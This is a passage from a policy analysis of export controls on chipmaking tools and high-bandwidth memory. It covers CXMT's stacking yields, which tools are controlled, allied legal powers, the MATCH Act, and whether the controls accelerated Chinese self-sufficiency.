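Low yields are a predictable result of stacking. Suppose that a stack has eight memory dies and that one failure anywhere ruins it. If each die has an 85 per cent chance of being added successfully, the chance that all eight succeed is 0.85 to the eighth power, or 27 per cent. At 95 per cent per die, it is 66 per cent. These success rates are invented, and CXMT's losses may come partly from the memory dies rather than the stacking. But a company can be far behind on finished stacks while being fairly close on each step, and a few improvements could bring it most of the way to SK Hynix's level. A 25 per cent yield in 2026 is therefore not good evidence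 of a lasting barrier.

Low yield is a serious problem for now. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to reach 30,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2026. At a 25 per cent yield, those wafers would provide as much usable memory as about 10,700 wafers at a 70 per cent yield, assuming the same number of dies per wafer.

The figure of 30,000 wafers a month now looks doubtful. A company that plans to begin only limited production of its best HBM in November or December is unlikely to be starting 30,000 HBM wafers a month by then, unless most of them are for older generations. Market shares also cast doubt on the figure. Popa cites Counterpoint Research's figures for HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026: 50 per cent for SK Hynix, 33 for Samsung and 18 for Micron. These add up to 101 because of rounding, but even if all three were rounded up as far as possible, at most half a per cent would remain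 for everyone else. Counterpoint may have missed some Chinese production, but probably not a large amount.

For CXMT's HBM production, the equipment to convert ordinary production lines matters more than the company's total capacity. On SemiAnalysis' figures, HBM took 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, about 2 per cent of CXMT's capacity. SemiAnalysis wrote in September 2025 that CXMT had not yet installed the conversion tools. It thought conversion was inevitable, but that well-designed sanctions could slow it "massively".

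### XMC on the list and further behind

BIS blacklisted XMC, with an exception for older tools, but the company is hard to use as a comparison because little is public about its progress. Epoch AI puts XMC's HBM output at a tenth of CXMT's, but that ratio is a modelling assumption, not evidence of how XMC is doing.

In *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production*, Tom's Hardware expressed "little doubt" that both companies could make HBM3 in volume in 2026 or 2027, but warned that assembly could limit them because thin dies warp and a new stacking process takes time to learn. No public report gives a yield or a confirmed generation for XMC comparable to the October figures for CXMT.

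CXMT was already China's largest DRAM maker and XMC had far less to build on, so it would be wrong to attribute the difference between them to the Entity List. The listing may also matter less if the companies pool their skills. Notebookcheck described a possible partnership between CXMT and XMC's parent, YMTC, which already bonds wafers directly, copper to copper, in its storage chips. The unlisted partner could then buy equipment that the listed one could not, although a supplier who knew of the plan would have to take it into account.

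### The tools for stacking memory

To build an HBM stack, a manufacturer etches holes through each memory die and fills them with copper, which carries signals and power between the layers. It then glues the wafer to a carrier, grinds it down to a few tens of micrometres, cuts it into dies and bonds the dies on top of one another. Epoch AI lists the equipment used to stack chips and notes whether export controls cover it.

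| Step | Main suppliers | Export-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Etching the vertical connections | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Lam yes, Tokyo Electron no |
| Lining and filling them with metal | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Yes |
| Thinning the wafers | Disco, Tokyo Seimitsu | Limited restrictions |
| Cutting wafers into dies | Disco, Panasonic, KLA and others | No |
| Temporary bonding to a carrier, and alignment | SUSS MicroTec, EV Group and others | No |
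| Bonding whole wafers, copper to copper | EV Group | No |
| Bonding single dies to a wafer, copper to copper | Besi, Applied Materials | No |
| Checking alignment and finding defects | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | No |

Epoch AI drew up this list to assess Huawei's plan to stack processor dies, so it does not fit HBM exactly. Today's HBM joins its layers with tiny solder bumps, and the two copper-to-copper rows matter mainly for later generations. The list also leaves out thermocompression bonders, the machines that make the solder joints. HBM3 bonders from the Korean company Hanmi are restricted, but SemiAnalysis thinks the restriction matters little because older machines can do the work more slowly without raising costs much.

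The first row is the clearest failure in the table. BIS had relied on controlling etching machines instead of listing CXMT, but Tokyo Electron's machines remain uncontrolled. SemiAnalysis reported in September 2025 that CXMT could still get leading equipment for these vertical connections from Japanese suppliers, and thought CXMT was probably still adding tools for HBM. Neither source has published a record of an order or delivery, so the evidence that CXMT can get the equipment is stronger than the evidence that it is using it.

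Most of the other openings have a different cause. Cutting, temporary bonding and inspection are outside the controls altogether, including for American suppliers such as KLA, so Japan and European governments cannot be blamed for failing to match an American restriction. BIS could have added those tools itself. (Epoch AI's "no" refers to the type of tool. An American supplier that knows its machine will make HBM in China may still need a licence.)

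The controls are most complete for the step of filling the holes. CXMT must use machines it already has, buy Chinese ones or obtain a licence. The toolmaker Naura offers both etching and deposition equipment, according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026). The article, published in the state-run Global Times, gives no figures for how well either works on memory stacks.

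CXMT can also leave some steps to other companies. SemiAnalysis reports that Korean and American memory makers form the connections and stack the dies in-house, while the Chinese packaging companies JCET and Tongfu are building capacity to do this for CXMT. According to Wccftech, JCET presented packaging for HBM3E at a trade show in 2026 and said it would reach 960 gigabytes a second per stack. Listing only CXMT would therefore have left a route open through the packaging companies. Controls on the critical machines throughout China would be harder to avoid, provided every country with a good supplier adopted them.

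### What Japan and the Netherlands adopted

Both governments tightened their rules after December 2024. The Netherlands extended its licence requirement to more measuring and inspection equipment from 1 April 2025, and Japan added chip and quantum-computing technologies to its controls in late May. These changes came about three and five months after the American compliance deadline. But neither government adopted the whole American list, as the case of etching machines shows.

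The larger differences are in the kinds of control each country can impose. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, from early 2025, distinguishes controls on listed goods, named buyers, particular uses and services. Japan and the Netherlands can add goods to their lists without waiting for an international agreement, and both did so in 2023, but they have much narrower powers than the United States to impose the other three kinds.

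The European Union and its members have no equivalent of the Entity List and would have to use sanctions to target a company. Japan has a list of buyers, but it covers only those linked to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. Washington used the argument that work on advanced chips is a weapons matter to stop Americans servicing Chinese factories, but neither the EU nor Japan treats it that way.

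Allied controls also mostly cover only goods leaving the country that imposes them. CSIS gives an example from 2019, when Japan began requiring individual licences to export certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Japanese firms responded by moving production to their South Korean subsidiaries, which was legal because Japan had no equivalent of the foreign direct product rule. According to SemiAnalysis, Japan and the Netherlands also do not match American re-export controls on chipmaking tools, so a restricted machine can reach China through a third country.

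CSIS concludes that the allies' slowness cannot be "entirely attributed to insufficient legal authorities", since they used old laws to impose new controls when they wanted to. Japan could add Tokyo Electron's etching machines to its export control list but has chosen not to, and the United States has chosen not to withdraw Japan's exemption. The December rules relied on one of the two governments changing its decision, and two years later neither has.

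### The MATCH Act

In 2026, members of Congress from both parties proposed a law to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican congressman, introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, on 2 April. His office's *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (2026) lists among the bill's first co-sponsors John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee that had collected the toolmakers' sales figures. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) records that four senators, including the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, introduced a companion bill on 13 April.

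The MATCH Act's main mechanism is a 150-day deadline for Japan, the Netherlands and other suppliers to match American restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers. If they did not, BIS would have to extend American jurisdiction over all their chipmaking tools built with American technology, according to *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), a statement by FDD Action, an advocacy group that supports the bill. Washington made this threat in the summer of 2024 and never carried it out. Under the bill, the executive could no longer choose to back down.

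The first version went much further than alignment. It also imposed new bans covering all of China and broad restrictions tied to particular companies, and an expert quoted in Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* (2026) called it a "runaway train". Within two weeks, after objections from allies and American technology companies, Baumgartner had prepared a narrower text:

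| Provision | Narrower text, April 2026 |
|---|---|
| China-wide ban on cryogenic etching machines, made by Lam Research and Tokyo Electron | Removed |
| China-wide restriction on ASML's immersion lithography machines | Kept |
| Ban on foreign sales to CXMT, YMTC and SMIC plants that may not use American tools | Kept |
| Licences for servicing machines in those plants | Kept, but without a policy of denial |
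| 150-day deadline for allies | Kept |

Cryogenic etching machines cut very deep, narrow holes at low temperatures. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* explains that dropping them from the bill was a smaller concession than it looks, because BIS already restricts their sale to advanced factories. The change mostly protects sales to older plants. It also protects an American company, while the remaining China-wide restriction affects a Dutch one.

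The bill indicates which gaps its sponsors thought remained. Three of its surviving provisions correspond to gaps in the December rules: the exemption for allied toolmakers, the Dutch immersion machines that Chinese factories kept buying, and foreign servicing. The bill also names CXMT, which BIS would not do. But as Reuters describes it, the sales ban covers only plants that Washington already bars from using American tools. CXMT is not on the Entity List, so whether the ban covers one of its plants would depend on whether that plant counts as making advanced memory. The original dispute over what a supplier knows about a factory could therefore continue even if the bill passes.

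Lawmakers' views do not prove that the gaps changed Chinese production. Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that without these tools China "can't make their own chips". That does not describe the Chinese industry well, because it already has hundreds of immersion machines installed.

Mast's committee approved the bill on 22 April. In July, Congress moved to add three export-control measures, apparently including the MATCH Act, to the annual defence bill, and China protested (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, citing Politico). His was the last approval needed,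 and leaders expected to release the text within days (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The main measure in the package is a ban on selling Nvidia's more advanced processors to China. As of 4 December none of the package was law, and the final wording on chipmaking tools had not been published.

The MATCH Act, if Congress passes it, could repeat the timing mistake of 2024 on a larger scale. Its 150-day deadline is five times as long as the 29 days that BIS allowed for HBM. Counted from late December 2026, it would expire in May 2027, more than a year after the bill first named its targets. CSIS figures suggest how much equipment China can buy with such warning. Japan and the Netherlands announced controls in March 2023 and enforced them from July and September, respectively. In June and July of that year, China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment,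 mostly from those two countries, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022.

### Whether the controls sped up Chinese self-sufficiency

Some critics make the opposite complaint, that the controls were harmful because they pushed Chinese chipmakers to buy Chinese equipment. A Chinese chipmaker that can buy a proven machine from Lam has little reason to risk its production on an untested Chinese one. When Washington blocks the purchase, or seems likely to, the Chinese toolmaker gets its first serious customer, which provides the revenue and practice it needs to improve. By this argument, stronger rules in December 2024 would have done more harm.

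News coverage in September 2026 seemed to provide figures for it. TechRadar's *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* relies on a South China Morning Post article, which uses data from the bank Morgan Stanley. The bank examined 229 companies that listed on Shanghai's Star Market between 2022 and 2026. About one in five of those listing in 2026 worked on a technology for which China depends on other countries, compared with fewer than one in ten in 2022. Of the 21 such companies in 2026, 19 were closely connected to semiconductors. By a looser definition, the share of companies contributing to self-sufficiency rose from 41 to about 60 per cent.

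This count of stock market listings cannot isolate the effect of any American rule. It begins in 2022, the year of the first big controls, so there is no earlier trend for comparison, and there is no comparison group. If 21 companies were a fifth of the 2026 listings, there were roughly 105 that year, which leaves only about 124 for the four years before it, too few to reveal a change of direction after December 2024. Companies also usually take years to go from founding to listing, so many of those that listed in 2026 must have started before the December rules, and some before any of the chip controls. A listing shows that investors will pay for a company's prospects, not that the company can make a working machine. TechRadar's suggestion that China may no longer need American hardware does not follow from these data.

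China's push for chip self-sufficiency was well under way before the December 2024 rules. The third round of the state's main chip investment fund began seven months earlier, in May 2024, and put $2 billion into CXMT, according to SemiAnalysis. American Affairs describes a network of some two thousand companies around Huawei, with a goal of roughly 70 per cent self-sufficiency by 2028. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* finds that the controls since 2022 have "clearly accelerated" this effort, which it also calls long-standing. That is a reasonable judgement of the controls as a whole, but it does not show how much of the acceleration came from the December 2024 rules.

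A better test would compare Chinese progress on tools that BIS newly restricted with progress on tools it left alone. If the rules were responsible, progress should have been faster on the restricted tools. Nobody appears to have published such a study, but one example from the unrestricted group counts against the critics' argument. China can freely import machines for copper-to-copper bonding, and Epoch AI reports that China's share of sales at Besi, the leading Dutch supplier, rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the fourth quarter. Naura still unveiled a Chinese version in March 2026. Fear of future controls may have encouraged it, so American policy may still have played a part, but no existing ban created the market for Naura's machine.

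Evidence from before the rules has the same limitation. In *The impact of the US-China chip ban on third parties*, Klement (2026) uses a European Commission study to argue that American bans merely redirected business to other countries while China's share of the world chip industry kept growing. The market-share data end in 2023 and cover all types of chips. The evidence supports the worry about allied suppliers more than the idea that restrictions are futile.

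The critics' best case against the December rules in particular concerns HBM. When Huawei and its competitors could still order from Samsung, few of them would have wanted Chinese memory that costs more and performs a generation behind its label. Now several Chinese chip designers are testing it. CXMT had reportedly begun collecting HBM equipment in early 2024, so the ban did not start the project, but it almost certainly gave CXMT more eager customers. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) links the decision to go ahead at low yields to China's memory shortage.

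But acceleration benefits China overall only if the extra Chinese memory outweighs the foreign memory lost, and in 2026 it falls well short. SemiAnalysis forecast that China would make 2 million stacks that year, while Samsung alone had been selling China 4.8 million a year before the final rush. Even if every Chinese stack held 24 gigabytes and existed only because of the ban, the total would be 48 million gigabytes, compared with 77 million from Samsung's older 16-gigabyte stacks. Chinese production has probably been well below the forecast, and Chinese demand for foreign HBM would have grown without the ban.

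A defender of the controls quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* similarly says of processors that restrictions impose "a large differential cost" on China even with smuggling. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, accepts that controls can delay China but argues that they cannot secure a lasting American lead without investment at home. Wessner's position is compatible with that of BIS, which had claimed only to be slowing China's production of AI chips.

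The balance could change later in the decade. Epoch AI cites analysts who expect CXMT to triple its total capacity by 2030 and raise the share it devotes to HBM from 9 per cent to more than 30. It would then make about ten times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026, and Chinese supply could exceed anything Samsung used to sell to China. How much of that supply the ban would have caused depends on whether CXMT would have built the same factories if its customers could still buy Korean memory.
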